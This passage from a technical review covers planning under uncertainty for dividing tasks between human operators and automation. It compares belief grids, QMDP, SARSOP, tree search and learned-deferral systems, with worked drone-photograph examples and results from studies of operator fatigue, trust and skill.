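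The researchers built the model from 72 earlier missions by 18 other people. The data had no moment-to-moment labels for performance, so they labelled every moment as good in the best quarter of missions and bad in the worst quarter. They used the middle half to estimate how performance changes over time. They solved the POMDP with SARSOP for several discount factors, then chose the policy with the best median result across many plausible versions of the model.

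Each participant played four missions, one with each policy.

| Policy | Mean number of fires put out | Standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random switching | 17.9 | 9.6 | 4 |
| MDP without a belief | 22.7 | 7.6 | 6 |
| POMDP with a belief | 23.4 | 5.7 | 14 |
| Always automatic | 25.6 | 5.0 | 9 |

The belief planner clearly beat random switching, which changed the driving mode and alarms every ten seconds. That is a weak baseline, because sudden changes of control can disrupt a person's work.

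The MDP is a more useful comparison because it uses the same classifiers but treats their latest output as the true state, so the difference between the two planners should show what a belief adds. But the best MDP policy was manual driving with alarms at all times, whatever the classifiers' output, so the experiment compared a belief planner with a constant rule. The difference of 0.7 fires was not statistically significant. The belief planner's lowest score was much higher than the MDP's, which suggests that it may protect people who cope badly with driving, but a minimum from 26 missions is unreliable.

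Leaving the robot on automatic produced the highest average and the lowest reported workload. Angelotti and colleagues exclude this policy from their main comparison because it gives people an easier task and because critical missions need a vigilant operator who can take responsibility. Their objection is reasonable, but the planner's reward depends only on fires, not on human control.

The classifiers had a balanced accuracy of about 0.67. One difficulty was that the heart measurements depended on a resting baseline, which could vary up to eightfold between missions for the same person. Chanel and colleagues report that more automation could help low-scoring players and hurt high-scoring ones, so another simple alternative to test would be choosing one mode for each person from an earlier practice score.

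### Newer work

*Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (Yusuf, Nasir and Khan, January 2026) models a factory worker with three levels of motivation and three of aggression, which makes nine hidden combinations. The robot can ask the worker to take a task, take it itself, encourage the worker or move further away. The case study has 419,904 states, including tasks and distances.

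The only observation in the case study is the worker's speed. A fast worker, for example, has a 70% probability of being both highly motivated and highly aggressive. The researchers chose this number and the others by hand, and they warn against using them in real work without further validation. The results come from one simulated sequence of three tasks, without a comparison policy.

To choose an action, the planner first solves the problem as if the worker's condition were visible. For each action, it then adds up the probabilities of the hidden states in which that action is best, and it picks the action with the highest total. This ignores how bad a wrong choice would be. In the drone example, suppose the automation succeeded 80% of the time and the operator was tired with probability 0.3. The planner would choose the operator, who is the better choice if alert (probability 0.7), even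 though the operator's overall chance of success would be only 72%.

In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, people worked with the automation and rated it. They gave the learned policy, which used physiological data, an average trust rating of 3.54, compared with 3.04 for rule-based automation. They also rated their workload lower with the learned policy (2.38 compared with 2.71). A version that kept adjusting itself during use had the highest workload rating, at 2.99. The paper suggests that such adjustments can make a system unpredictable.

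### How much do the signals reveal?

Balanced accuracy allows a rough comparison of these signals. It averages the chances of correctly identifying each of two states from one observation, so guessing scores 0.5. The table uses published classifier results for the two physiological planners and values calculated from the fitted probabilities for the others.

| Task | Hidden condition | Observation | Balanced accuracy |
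|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting objects | Trust | Interrupting, path obstructed | 0.76 |
| Collecting objects | Trust | Interrupting, path clear | 0.52 |
| Choosing armour | Trust | Following the advice | 0.99 |
| Choosing armour | Workload | Response time | 0.83 |
| Flying with drones | Workload | Heart signals | 0.65 |
| Fighting fires | Team performance | Heart, eyes, inputs and mission data | 0.67 |
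| Drone photographs (invented example) | Fatigue | Good or bad photograph | 0.80 |

The physiological classifiers had to match labels from outside the model, such as task difficulty or the final score. The fitting method for the trust and workload models could define the hidden states in whatever way best separated the observed behaviour. The 0.99 for following advice therefore measures how well the model's two states separate the decisions, not how well either state matches what people feel. These results don't show that behaviour reveals the operator's state better than heart signals do.

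As in the drone example, some of the object-collecting robot's actions reveal nothing about the person. The person always takes over when the robot asks for help, so asking doesn't show how much they trust it. The planner learns most by letting the robot try an obstructed object, which is also when the robot is most likely to fail.

### How many hidden states can the data support?

Nearly all of the models tested on people use two levels for each hidden variable. Mangalindan and colleagues explain that the amount of data and computation needed usually limits trust models to two levels. Even with two levels, the data from their 33 participants left several probabilities for the low-trust state uncertain by 0.3 or more. The larger models needed either repeated questionnaires, as in the table-clearing study, or the assumption that trust and workload change independently, as in the armour study.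 The nine-state factory model is not based on data.

As in the mine search, a model with two levels of trust can also miss lasting differences between people. It may treat someone who is always cautious like someone who has just lost trust, although asking for help may restore only the second person's trust. None of these models has a separate hidden variable for a person's permanent habits.

### Did keeping a belief help?

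These studies mostly compared their planners with fixed or random policies. In the mine search, reviewers could choose the playback speed. People in the object-collecting and table-clearing tests could step in at any attempt, but none of these studies let people choose the robot's driving mode or how much explanation to see. For future work, Angelotti and colleagues suggest letting operators choose the driving mode. Such a test would show whether a planner estimates people's condition better than they do themselves.

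None of the studies cleanly isolates the gain from keeping a belief about the operator. The 2016 eye-tracking experiment compared planners with and without information about the operator, but the two may also have sent different numbers of requests. The firefighting study compared planners with and without a belief, but the one without it did not use any information about the operator's condition. A cleaner test would give two planners the same sensors and let both respond to the current readings, but let only one combine readings over time.

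It would also need many more participants. In the firefighting study, the standard error of the 0.7-fire difference could have been as large as 1.9 fires, depending on how consistently each person scored from one mission to the next. If the true benefit of using a belief were 0.7 fires, detecting it reliably would probably take several hundred people.

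## When does another method serve better than a grid?

The planners for the mine search and the object-collecting robot used a belief grid. The table-clearing and firefighting planners used SARSOP, and the planner that varied how much a robot explained used QMDP. When an operator has two hidden conditions, the belief is a single probability, and a grid over it takes so little computation that these other methods can save little. They become useful when a model has many hidden states, but each has a drawback.

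### QMDP: assuming that the state will soon be known

QMDP first solves the problem as if the operator's hidden state were visible, which gives each action a value in each state. The planner then averages these values over its belief and takes the action with the highest average. This shortcut assumes that the state becomes visible after one step. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) credits the method to Littman and colleagues (1995).

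In the drone example this takes four numbers, one for each action in each condition. The operator is ahead by about 0.16 photographs when alert, and the automation is ahead by about 0.38 when the operator is tired, so the two actions tie at a belief of about 0.29 that the operator is tired. Each further hidden state adds one number per action, whereas a belief grid grows much faster.

The two-task example shows what the planner loses. Suppose again that the operator is tired with probability 0.55 and that this condition does not change between tasks. If the planner knew the condition before the second task, that task would be worth 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.735. QMDP adds this amount to both options:

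- operator first: 0.57 + 0.735 = 1.305;
- automation first: 0.60 + 0.735 = 1.335.

QMDP therefore chooses the automation, although the true values are 1.242 for the operator and 1.200 for the automation. It overestimates both values, but overestimates the automation's by more, because it assumes that the automation's photograph reveals everything about the operator when it actually reveals nothing.

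As long as the operator's condition stays fixed, QMDP assigns the same value to the future whichever action comes first. Its threshold is then 0.5 however many tasks remain, while the best threshold rises to 0.71 with four tasks left. QMDP never acts just to learn about the operator, but *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) explains that solvers of this kind still work quite well when rewarding actions also change the belief in the way the planner needs.

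The loss from using QMDP over a long shift can be small. With recovery, exact belief tracking and a discount factor of 0.95, QMDP yields about 13.70 photographs from an alert start, compared with 13.86 for the best policy and 13.59 for the policy from the rounded eleven-point grid. QMDP therefore does better here than a badly mapped grid. It relieves the operator too early, but the operator at least recovers while resting. In the original model without recovery, QMDP relieves the operator permanently at a belief of 0.26, although the best threshold is about 0.75. It then yields about 13.3 photographs instead of 13.5 and loses about a sixth of what the operator contributes.

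### QMDP in motor training

*Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) used QMDP to teach people an unfamiliar movement. Participants wore a glove that measured 20 finger-joint angles, and they had to work out how to steer a cursor to targets with their fingers. Before each of the 480 movements, the planner chose which finger, if any, would receive a short vibration. The hidden state was the learner's skill, which had seven levels. The planner inferred it from how close the cursor came to the target and how straight its path was.

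The researchers fitted an IOHMM to data from five people and then compared three groups of ten. The first group received no vibrations. The second received vibrations selected by a rule that favoured the finger already closest to a calculated ideal posture, and the third received vibrations selected by the QMDP planner.

| Measure over all movements | *p*-value against no vibrations | *p*-value against the simple rule |
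|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target | 0.064 | 0.025 |
| Straightness of the path | 0.105 | 0.500 |

The planner's group had the better average on both measures, but only one of the four differences is significant at the usual 5% level (the paper uses 10% for these tests). The group also reached the model's threshold for mastery significantly sooner than the others. That result is less independent, because the skill estimate comes from the same model used to choose the vibrations.

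QMDP ignores the value of probing, but this probably did little harm in this task. The glove recorded every movement whether or not a finger had vibrated, so the planner received evidence about skill after any choice. A drone planner gets no evidence about the operator's skill when it chooses the automation.

Kamboj and colleagues also changed the method so that the planner draws one skill level at random from the belief instead of averaging over it. The planner then picks an action suited to that level, again with some randomness. A drone planner that drew the operator's condition this way would give the operator 45% of tasks at a belief of 0.55, so it would sometimes probe by accident. It would also sometimes relieve an operator who was almost certainly alert.

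The study did not compare QMDP with another solver. A grid with step 0.1 would have needed 8,008 belief points for each of the 12 possible moves between targets, or about 96,000 in all. That is manageable, but the researchers would also have had to divide the two continuous measurements into steps.

### Point-based solvers

A grid stores a value at each point and estimates the values between points by rounding or interpolation. A *point-based solver* stores a value and a slope, which together define a straight line across the whole belief space. Each line gives the value of one plan, like the six plans for two drone tasks, and the solver keeps only the lines that are best at its chosen beliefs.

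Suppose it is applied to that two-task problem, with fatigue included, and selects the beliefs 0 and 0.55. At 0, the best plan is to use the operator twice. At 0.55, the best plan is to probe, then keep the operator only after a good photograph. Each plan's value is a straight line over the beliefs, and the higher of the two lines gives the exact value at every belief up to 0.57. Interpolating between the same two points would give a value about 0.01 too high at a belief of 0.3.

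Above a belief of 0.57, the best plan is to use the automation twice, but the solver has not found that plan. At a belief of 0.8, the better of its lines gives 0.99 photographs, while using the automation twice would give 1.20. *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (2019) notes more generally that the lines cover the entire belief space, but their values are less reliable at beliefs that the solver treated as unlikely to be reached. Any error is an underestimate, because each line gives the value of a plan that the planner could carry out.

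These solvers differ mainly in how they choose the beliefs. Point-based value iteration (PBVI), published by Pineau and colleagues in 2003, adds points by simulating actions and observations from the points it already has. According to *Stochastic 2-D Motion Planning with a POMDP Framework* (2018), the work in each round grows with the square of the number of points. SARSOP, from 2008, is more selective. According to *Deep reinforcement learning for the olfactory search POMDP* (2023), it builds a tree of beliefs that near-optimal actions can reach from the starting belief and prunes the other branches.

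SARSOP also maintains an upper bound on the value function. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that the two bounds give the optimal value when they meet. If the user stops the computation before then, the gap between the bounds still limits how much a better policy could gain. This gap is usually far more informative than the theoretical error bounds for a grid.

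A solver that skips unreachable beliefs saves little work when the belief is a single probability. In the drone example, a shift that starts with an alert operator never reaches a belief above 0.9 under the best policy, so the solver would skip only one of the eleven grid points. It would save much more with seven trust levels, because most of the 8,008 grid points describe combinations of probabilities that no sequence of observations would produce.

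However, the policy depends on the initial belief given to the solver. In the two fitted trust models for supervised robots, the probability of low initial trust is 18% and 94%. A solver started from 18% would concentrate its computation on beliefs that matter less where the figure is 94%.

### Tree search from the current belief

The methods so far compute a policy before the shift. *Tree search* plans during the shift, and only from the current belief. Steyvers and Mayer's adviser searched every branch up to a fixed horizon. The computation this takes grows quickly with the horizon, because each extra step multiplies the number of branches.

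POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010, samples the branches instead. It draws a hidden state from the current belief, simulates a sequence of actions and observations from that state, and records the total reward. It averages these totals for each possible first action and runs more simulations of the actions that have done well so far. After many simulations, it takes the action with the highest average, observes the real result, updates the belief and starts again.

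This method requires only a simulator, and the number of hidden states hardly matters as long as the planner can draw samples from them. But the averages it computes from simulations are noisy. With two tasks left and a fixed operator condition, probing at a belief of 0.55 is better than using the automation by 0.042 photographs. The planner would need about 2,300 simulations of each option to reduce the standard error of the difference to half that amount. A wrong choice between nearly equal options loses little on any one occasion, but near-ties are common in these problems, so the planner may choose different actions for the same belief on different days. The method also produces no table of decisions that a supervisor could check before the shift.

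### Grouping hidden states before building the grid

Li and colleagues keep the grid but group the hidden states into *features* and put the grid on the probabilities of the groups. At step 0.1, a grid over the nine combinations of three fatigue and three workload levels needs 43,758 points, but only 66 if a designer groups the combinations into "fit", "strained" and "unfit".

The planner has to assume how probability divides within a group, for example equally among its members. The grid therefore cannot distinguish an operator who is unfit from fatigue and needs a rest from one who is unfit from overload and only needs a shorter queue. Each group should contain states that call for the same action now and respond to it in the same way later.

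Li and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of problem. In Rocksample, a robot crosses a square map and collects rocks without knowing which are valuable, though it can check them with a noisy sensor. In CAGE-2, a program defends a simulated computer network and has 145 possible actions.

| Problem | Hidden states | Groups | Grid step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocksample, 4 × 4 map, 4 rocks | 257 | No grouping | 1/3 |
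| Rocksample, 5 × 5 map, 5 rocks | 801 | No grouping | 1/2 |
| Rocksample, 5 × 5 map, 7 rocks | 3,201 | No grouping | 1/2 |
| Rocksample, 7 × 7 map, 8 rocks | 12,545 | No grouping | 1 |
| Rocksample, 10 × 10 map, 10 rocks | 102,401 | 9,216 | 1 |
| CAGE-2 | At least 10⁴⁷ | 427,500 | 1 |

On the three smallest problems, SARSOP and a related solver, HSVI, matched the grid method or achieved lower costs, but on the larger ones they required too much computation to run. QMDP and PBVI had higher costs than the grid method on every problem, even though they took more computing time beforehand. With one second per decision, the tree-search method POMCP did worse than the grid method, while AdaOPS, a newer tree-search method, did slightly better than the grid.

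Only POMCP and two reinforcement-learning methods could be compared with the grid on CAGE-2. The grid method had the lowest cost after 8.5 minutes of preparation. It took 0.95 seconds per decision, while POMCP was allowed 30 seconds. Li and colleagues attribute part of this result to groups designed for the problem, based on the attacker's location, its next target and the arrangement of decoys.

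The grids in these tests are very coarse. With a step of 1, every grid point puts all the probability on one state or group, and rounding moves each belief to the point for its most probable state or group. The planner compensates by looking one step ahead from a much more detailed belief.

A grid this coarse would fail for an operator who tires slowly. After one task, an alert operator is tired with probability 0.094, which rounds to 0, so the drone planner would value the future as if alert operators never tired. With one-step lookahead, it would use the operator at beliefs below about 0.10, the automation up to 0.53, the operator again up to 0.71, and the automation above that. Rocksample does not reveal this weakness because its rocks keep their value while the robot is elsewhere.

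Problem size also matters. The smallest Rocksample problem has 257 states, while the operator models tested on people have two to seven. For models that small, SARSOP did better than grouping in the tests.

### Policies that use only the last few observations

A planner can also choose actions from a fixed window of recent actions and observations, without using a belief. Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, prove that such a policy is nearly optimal if two planners that start with different beliefs and then see the same observations end up with nearly the same belief. If the beliefs converge exponentially, the loss from using a window also shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer.

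Their test for an exponential rate is simple to apply. Let *δ*(*T*) be the overlap between the next-state probabilities from two different hidden states, and *δ*(*Q*) the overlap between the observation probabilities, taking the least favourable pair of states in each case. Old beliefs fade exponentially if

(1 − *δ*(*T*)) (2 − *δ*(*Q*)) < 1.

While the drone operator works, the overlaps are 0.094 and 0.4, and the product is 0.906 × 1.6 = 1.45, so the test fails. The test is a sufficient condition but not a necessary one, and the operator's results still quickly outweigh the starting belief. Two planners that start with beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9 end at 0.14 and 0.18 after seeing five good photographs.

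While the automation works, the overlaps are 0.05 and 1 and the product is 0.95. The test passes, but old beliefs fade so slowly that the gap between two planners' beliefs takes about fourteen rests to halve.

This slow fading makes a short window dangerous. If the policy uses only the records of the last five tasks, then once the automation has done five in a row, the window is the same after six rests as after sixty. A fixed policy must either bring the operator back at that point or never do so, much like a planner whose belief is stuck on a coarse grid. After a bad photograph has raised the belief to 0.840, the operator needs eleven rests to bring it below 0.5, so the window must cover at least eleven tasks. Each task has three possible records (automation, good photograph or bad photograph), which makes 3¹¹ = 177,147 possible windows, whereas the belief would need eleven grid points,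 or 101 on a fine grid.

A window suits settings where every action produces an informative observation, such as the motor-training task. It is also attractive when designers do not trust their probabilities enough to update a belief with them.

### Learned deferral

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same division of work as *learning to defer*, in which a system learns from examples when to hand a case to a human expert. The system usually uses the case itself as input, such as an X-ray image, so it can send an expert the images that are hard for the classifier. Operator planners, by contrast, have mostly treated tasks of the same kind as interchangeable. Two papers from 2026 extend learned deferral to experts whose accuracy changes, without planning over beliefs.

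FALCON, a system Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, treats fatigue as observable. Its state consists of the current image and the number of cases the expert has already handled. Reinforcement learning finds a policy that maximises accuracy while keeping the expert's share of cases within set limits. Each training session uses a new simulated expert who warms up and tires at randomly chosen rates.

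FALCON scored higher than four earlier methods on four image collections, where the score was accuracy averaged over all possible shares of work between expert and classifier. On the CIFAR-100 images it scored 74.0, and the best earlier method scored 71.0. Its lead on the other three collections was between 0.9 and 1.5 points. When the simulated experts tired faster than those in training, FALCON scored 71.7 and the best earlier method scored 67.5.

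The earlier methods assume that experts never tire, so the comparison favours FALCON. A more demanding comparison gave an ordinary deferral system a memory and an estimate of the expert's workload. These additions improved its results when the expert handled few cases but worsened them when the expert handled many, and FALCON did better throughout. Planning for how each referral affects later ones therefore seems to provide a benefit beyond tracking the workload.

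FALCON does not take into account whether the expert has been right. It treats two experts who have each handled 60 cases the same, even if one has made ten mistakes in a row. A planner with mixed observability could use the number of cases handled as the visible state and keep a belief about how well the individual expert tolerates the work.

Mou and colleagues (November 2026) feed a recurrent neural network the current case and whether the expert was right on the last case sent to them. If the classifier handled the previous case, the network receives the same expert result again. For image classification, they simulated experts from the accuracy curves of three real annotators and tested each system on sequences of 50 images.

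| What the deferral rule can use besides the image | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Position in the sequence, with a separate rule for each step | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network with the expert's results | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network without the expert's results | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from knowing the time. The simulated expert follows the same curve in training and testing, so the network can learn when accuracy will drop. The expert's actual results add at most 0.36 points. They matter somewhat more when the expert departs from the learned pattern. When accuracy unexpectedly dropped by 15 percentage points, they added as much as 0.58 points.

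The results were similar on chest X-rays. For an expert who followed an exaggerated weekly fatigue pattern, both versions raised the average area under the ROC curve, a measure of diagnostic accuracy, from 0.79 to 0.84. On abusive tweets, the recurrent network scored 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points higher than a system that ignored time.

Both papers rely on simulated experts. FALCON's test with a real fatigue curve, in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, still used simulated answers. Mou and colleagues also replayed the three annotators' recorded answers and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the last too small to distinguish from chance. But those annotators had labelled all 200 images without a break, so the replay could not show how they would have performed if the system had given them fewer.

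In this second system, the expert's accuracy depends on the time and not on the system's choices, so resting the expert has no benefit. The system compares the expert and the classifier one case at a time and does not defer cases to learn about the expert. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when the expert recovers, and they suggest deferring occasionally to gather feedback. A belief planner can calculate when such a deferral is worthwhile.

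### How hard the general problem is

POMDP planning is hard in the worst case, whichever method is used. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) reviews the theory. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that exact planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems. Approximate planning is also hard in general.

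The new result in Dobson and colleagues' paper covers *ρ-decodable* problems, in which some rule can guess the hidden state from a single observation and be right with probability at least *ρ*, whatever the state. For a fixed *ρ*, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. If *ρ* is one half, the chance that seven guesses in a row are all wrong is below 1%. Because the planner has no way to identify the correct guesses, it keeps probabilities for how long ago the last one occurred, and puts these on a grid instead of the probabilities of the hidden states.

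This result changes little for most operator models. With two hidden states, a random guess is right half the time, so every two-state problem meets the condition, but a grid already solves these problems quickly. The result matters for models with many hidden states and informative observations.

Golowich and colleagues showed in 2022 that no algorithm could be much faster for a similar class, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis about the difficulty of a standard logic problem. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The 2022 lower bound is therefore no longer established, although this does not show that a faster algorithm exists. The PSPACE-hardness of exact planning does not depend on the hypothesis.

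### Choosing a method

The number of hidden states narrows the choice first.

| Hidden states | Reasonable first choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Grid with interpolation and exact belief tracking | At most 66 points at step 0.1, and a finer step is affordable |
| 4 to several hundred | SARSOP | It works on reachable beliefs and reports how far the policy may be from the best |
| Thousands or more | Grouped states with a grid, or tree search | SARSOP may not finish; grouping needs knowledge of the problem, and tree search needs time at each decision |

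These limits are approximate. With five hidden states, a grid with step 0.1 has 1,001 points and is still practical, but a grid is no longer practical if slow recovery requires a step of 0.01.

Whether a simpler method will do depends on the quality of the observations. If every action gives similar evidence about the operator, QMDP loses little and a short window of recent results may be enough. If single observations nearly reveal the operator's state, the planner can often act on the latest one alone. But if the planner can't observe the operator while delegating, as in the drone example and the mine search, it needs a method that can account for the value of a probe and remember what it learned before a long rest.

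A grid makes a policy easy to inspect when someone has to approve it in advance, an advantage that benchmark scores do not measure. For two workload levels and 21 queue lengths, the whole policy fits on a page as a table of 231 actions, which a supervisor can check for entries that make no sense. Evaluating SARSOP's policy at the grid points produces the same kind of table. Reviewers have to test a tree search or a neural network case by case, so they can more easily miss a rare but serious mistake.

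## What happens when the operator model is wrong?

Every method so far, from the grid to tree search, plans with a model of the operator, and a better solver can't correct a wrong model. The model may have the wrong rates of fatigue or recovery, or it may describe an average person who differs from the one on duty. Its hidden states may not match any real condition. People may also change their behaviour because a planner is assigning their work.

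An error usually lasts longer when the model makes the operator look too bad, because the planner stops assigning tasks and gets no more evidence. When the model makes the operator look too good, the planner keeps assigning tasks and the failures correct its belief.

### The wrong fatigue rate in the drone mission

Costen and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong fatigue rate in the mission that the drone example comes from. The drone needs one good photograph at each of four waypoints. A repeated photograph uses 20 units of petrol and a flight between waypoints uses 60, so the choice of who takes the photographs affects only the petrol used on repeats. On average, repeats over the whole mission would use about 9 units with an operator who stayed alert, 53 with the automation and 187 with an operator who was tired from the start.

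The researchers compared three policies over 2,000 simulated missions. The first kept a belief about the operator, updated it after every photograph and planned with the tree-search method POMCP instead of a grid. The second came from Feng's model, in which the operator tires after a known number of tasks. The third assumed that the operator tires at random, but it ignored the photographs and guessed the operator's condition by sampling from the assumed probabilities. Even when all three used the correct fatigue rate, the belief-based policy used the least petrol. The other two often treated an alert operator as tired, or a tired one as alert.

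Next, the researchers planned for operators with an even chance of tiring within seven tasks, but simulated operators for whom that number ranged from one to 13. When operators tired sooner than assumed, Feng's policy used far more petrol than the belief-based one. An alert operator needs only 4.4 photographs on average to finish the mission, so there is little reason to switch if the operator is expected to stay alert for seven tasks. The belief-based policy stayed much closer to the result it would have achieved with the correct rate.

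Failures can correct a belief based on the wrong tiring rate. Suppose the operator takes one good photograph and then tires, while the planner assumes a tiring rate of 0.094 per task. After the good photograph, the planner's probability that the operator is tired is 0.094. One bad photograph raises it to 0.48 and a second to 0.88, which is high enough to switch to the automation. If the planner had known that this operator tires with probability 0.5 per task, the first bad photograph would have raised the belief to 0.94. The wrong rate therefore delays the switch by about one bad photograph.

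The test changed only the tiring rate. The success probabilities were correct, and the simulated operators followed the same two-state model that the planner used. The mine-search tests also kept the structure of the model. In those tests, Gupta and Srivastava found that errors of up to 40% in the workload transition probabilities changed the reward by less than 5%.

### Unknown skill in Angry Birds

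The second test by Costen and colleagues had a hidden condition that does not change. It used the computer game Angry Birds, in which a player catapults birds at pigs sheltered by a structure. The level had five birds and six pigs, and before each shot the planner chose between an automatic player and a "human" of unknown skill.

Two programs simulated the human. The skilled one had won the game's AI competition in 2013 and 2014, while the unskilled one aimed at a random pig and ignored obstacles. The automatic player chose at random among the unobstructed shots. The researchers recorded 150 games by each program to estimate how a shot changed the numbers of birds and pigs.

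The comparison policy modelled every human as an average of the skilled and unskilled players. It performed about as well as the belief-based policy when nearly all the humans were skilled or nearly all were unskilled. When 25%, 50% or 75% were skilled, the belief-based policy hit more pigs because it could adjust to earlier shots.

The planner also worked when its starting belief was wrong. When it started with a 50% chance that the player was skilled, it still beat the average-human policy with the same assumption, whatever the true share of skilled players. Costen and colleagues found no significant difference between this planner and one given the true share. But a 50% belief is easy to correct, because a few shots can move it either way. They did not test a starting belief that was nearly certain and wrong.

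Neither test involved real people. Both were also short, so a planner that wrongly stopped relying on an operator could not lose much. In Angry Birds, that mistake could affect at most the four remaining shots.

### Why a mistaken belief in fatigue can last

The same mistake can do much more harm over a long shift. Suppose a bad photograph has correctly raised the probability that the drone operator is tired to 0.840. The true recovery rate is 0.05 per rest, but a planner may assume a different rate. For simplicity, every planner recalls the operator when its probability that the operator is tired falls below 0.5.

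| Assumed recovery rate | Rests before recall | True probability of tiredness at recall | Operator's chance of a good photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 (correct) | 11 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 52 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| 0 | Never | – | – |

The planner that assumes fast recovery recalls the operator too early and loses about 0.13 photographs on that task. But it then uses the new photograph to update its belief. If the photograph is bad, the belief returns to 0.86 and the planner gives the operator another rest.

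The planner that assumes slow recovery gets no such correction. By the time it gives the operator tasks again, the operator has been the better choice for about 40 tasks. If it assumes a recovery rate of zero, its mistaken belief remains even after the operator has fully recovered, so it never gives the operator another task. Learned deferral systems that rarely consult an expert have the same weakness.

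Published models are little help in choosing the rate, because neither Costen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues include recovery during a session, such as over a lunch break. Zhang and colleagues only reset the expert's fatigue between sessions, as if after a night's sleep.

A mistaken belief about skill can last in the same way. Suppose an operator has a constant but unknown success rate, and the planner starts as if it had seen three good photographs and one bad one. Its estimate is 3/4, so it chooses the operator over the automation, which succeeds 60% of the time. If the first two photographs are bad, the estimate falls to 3/6. A planner that considers only the next task then switches to the automation and never switches back. An operator whose true rate is 0.7 has a 9% chance of spoiling the first two photographs, after which this planner would always use the less accurate automation.

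*Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves a more general result of this kind for a series of agents who choose between options with unknown success rates. Each agent applies Bayes' rule to everything that earlier agents observed, but acts only on its current belief and never explores. Such agents can settle on the worse option. Planning further ahead makes this less likely, because the planner then assigns some value to what it might learn.

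### Paying for information about the operator

A simple safeguard is to give a relieved operator an occasional task regardless of the belief. In the drone example, giving the operator one task in ten would lose an average of 0.03 photographs per task if the operator were still tired, whereas leaving a recovered operator idle loses 0.3. A planner with an assumed recovery rate of zero would calculate that these tests have no value once its belief that the operator is tired is high enough, so the designer has to add them to guard against errors in the model.

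Another option is to reward the planner for learning about the operator. Costen, Gautier and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, studied several robots that share one operator, whose chances of success are unknown. Each robot bids for help, and the highest bidder gets it. Because each robot plans only a short way ahead and only for its own tasks, its bid undervalues what the whole group could learn from watching the operator work. The researchers therefore added a bonus for actions expected to reduce uncertainty about the operator.

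In a simulation with two robots, planning with a moderate bonus for learning about the person did as well as planning for both robots together, and took two minutes per decision instead of 10.5. The robots learned too little when the bonus was too small, and when it was too large they asked for help mainly to learn and earned less. In a second simulation with four robots, the bidding system averaged −132 points per robot, compared with −200 for a method that treats the person's success rates as known. The two-robot test is better evidence for the bonus itself, because the comparison method in the four-robot test could not learn about the person at all.

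### Operators who differ from the average

Success probabilities that are correct on average can still be wrong for an individual. For example, a drone operator who never tires and succeeds 70% of the time would do better than the automation, but the planner's model uses 90% for an alert operator and 30% for a tired one. The planner therefore treats this operator's ordinary mistakes as signs of fatigue. After a run of good photographs, its belief that the operator is tired settles at about 0.14. One bad photograph then raises it to 0.58, and the planner makes the operator rest for three tasks. If the first photograph after that rest is also bad, the next rest lasts twelve tasks.

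Experience is one source of such differences. *SAPS* (2026) describes a system that blends a person's steering with a pretrained robot controller. In simulation, experienced operators succeeded in 92.6–97.4% of attempts while steering for 10.8–30.0% of the time. A broader group of users had to intervene more, so one fixed estimate of how much a person contributes would suit neither group. Less experienced people may still gain more from the system because they find it harder to control the robot alone.

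A planner can allow for such differences by adding the type of person to the hidden state. For the drone, the states could be "alert", "tired" and "steady", which would need 66 grid points instead of 11 at a step of 0.1. The planner would then infer the person's type from the photographs.

In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) tested this idea with the roles reversed. A machine acts, and a simulated adviser of unknown quality suggests what to do. An adviser of quality 0 suggests actions at random. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3 points, an adviser of quality 1 suggests the best one about 67% of the time, and an adviser of quality 5 almost always does. The adaptive planner keeps a probability for each of five quality levels and updates these probabilities with every suggestion.

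The table gives average rewards on a version of the rock-collecting problem Rocksample, with free advice at every step.

| Planner | Adviser of quality 1 | Adviser of quality 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Receives no advice | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Assumes quality 1 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| Assumes quality 5 | 15.0 | 27.9 |
| Learns the quality | 23.6 | 27.8 |

Overestimating a poor adviser was much worse than having no advice. The adaptive planner did about as well as one that was given the adviser's quality from the start.

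Asmar and Kochenderfer also changed the adviser's quality during some simulations. A planner that allowed for a 5% chance of change at each step adjusted faster than one that assumed a fixed quality. But it also gives less weight to evidence as it ages, even when the adviser has not changed. Without new suggestions, its belief about the adviser returns almost to complete uncertainty in about 33 steps.

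The advantage of adaptation disappeared when asking for advice carried a penalty. In another version of Rocksample, each request lost the planner one point, and the adaptive planners never asked, however good the adviser was. They presumably earned the same 10.2 points as a planner without an adviser. A planner that assumed quality 5 earned 11.8 with the best adviser, but only 3.2 with a random one. Asmar and Kochenderfer consider it rational not to ask, given the planners' starting belief. That may be true, but without asking, the planners could not discover that their adviser was excellent. Allowing for change did not help either, because under the starting belief even the first request was not worth a point.

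### Hidden states that match nothing real

A hidden state can predict results well even if its name is wrong, as may be true of "high workload" in the mine search. The error matters when the planner chooses an action that suits the name but not the real cause.

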